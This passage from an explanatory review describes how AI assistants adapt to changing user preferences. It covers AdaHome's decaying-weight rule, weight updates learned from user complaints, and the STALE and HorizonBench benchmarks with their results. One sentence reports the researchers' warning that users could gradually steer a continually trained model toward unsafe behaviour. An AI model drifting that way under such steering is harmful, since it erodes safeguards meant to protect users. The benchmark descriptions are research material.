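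The chance that a device should be on is the total weight of the choices in which it was on, divided by the total weight of all choices. A choice loses half its weight in about a week.

Suppose someone watches a film every evening and has turned the lamp off three times in a row. They then start leaving it on, always giving the same command. AdaHome switches the lamp on if the result is above 50%.

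| Evenings with the lamp on | Weight for off | Weight for on | Chance of on | AdaHome's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 0.90 | 29% | Off |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.72 | 46% | Off |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.46 | 57% | On |

One exception does not change the habit, but three in a row do. Lim and colleagues tested the system on 30 scripted eight-turn sequences. They compared it with a method that adds similar past choices to the model's prompt and updates the stored preference whenever the user's choice changes.

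| Pattern | Measure | Retrieval from memory | AdaHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable routine | Repeats the usual setting | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Temporary deviation | Returns to the usual setting | 10% | 80% |
| Lasting shift | Adopts the new setting | 30% | 100% |
| Lasting shift | Average turns needed | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The retrieval method did badly after exceptions partly because it replaces the stored habit with the exception. It appears to adapt slightly faster after a lasting shift, but its average can only include the 30% of cases where it adapted at all. If the sequences were divided equally among the three patterns, each case in the middle two rows accounts for ten percentage points, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

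AdaHome's rule handles only on/off settings and doesn't account for the reason for a choice. Applied to food, it might start suggesting fish to a vegetarian who had ordered salmon for three guests. AdaHome does ask for approval before acting on an ambiguous command, which would give the user a chance to object.

### Adapting by changing the model's weights

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, update a model's weights during use, after each batch of interactions. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the model this complaint and checks how likely it now finds each token of its original answer:

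signal for a token = log(probability given the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that token less likely in future. An unrelated next message gives a signal close to zero, so it has little effect on the weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example to detailed and professional summaries, and the model then reversed its style too. The researchers plot this change as a curve and describe it as quick, but don't state how many interactions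 it took.

Even 50 interactions would be slow for someone who could write "keep it short", but the change lasts into later conversations without a reminder. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. The simulated users commented on the style of each answer, so these experiments don't cover users whose preferences change without comment. They also don't cover temporary exceptions, and the method can't distinguish them from lasting changes. The team warns that users could gradually steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour.

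### Changes hidden in months of conversation

An event in someone's life can also make an old preference out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. Its 400 scenarios place two such remarks in a long history, and three kinds of question test whether the model has adjusted.

| Question | Change to the same fact | Indirect consequence |
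|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request affected by the change | 71% | 55% |

*Correct answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested. The broken leg is an indirect consequence, while setting up utilities in a new city changes the same fact (where the user lives).*

As in Dey and colleagues' experiment, the model didn't always act on a change it had recognised. A memory system that checks old facts against each new remark and marks them as current, outdated or unknown raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but its scores on ordinary requests were only 32% and 43%. A broken leg is also a temporary exception, and STALE doesn't test whether the model suggests cycling again once the leg has healed.

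*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each history covers six months and averages about 4,300 turns. In one history, a restaurant owner likes replies that tell a story, but after several events in her life she prefers step-by-step plans. She later asks for a confidence boost before a debate, and the model has to choose the reply she would now like best from five options, one of which is a story.

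Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the test included only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so the changes explain little of the difficulty. Evidence that models keep choosing the old preference is mixed. If wrong answers were spread evenly, the old preference would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 38.2% when OpenAI's o3 wrote the histories, but 25.7% and 24.6% when two other models wrote them.

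A smaller test on 200 of the questions gives clearer evidence about what goes wrong.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Stating the change did help, which suggests that the models had failed to infer it. But some of the changes are debatable. When three people saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases, and all three chose it in 70%.

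Li and colleagues also measured how often real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described new experiences they were planning and rated six related preferences before and after. In 17.5% of 470 cases, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because changes this large were uncommon, an assistant that hears about a new experience would often be right to keep the old preferences. The true effect of the experiences may be even smaller, because the estimate excludes cancelled plans, which could have shown how much ratings vary without the experience.
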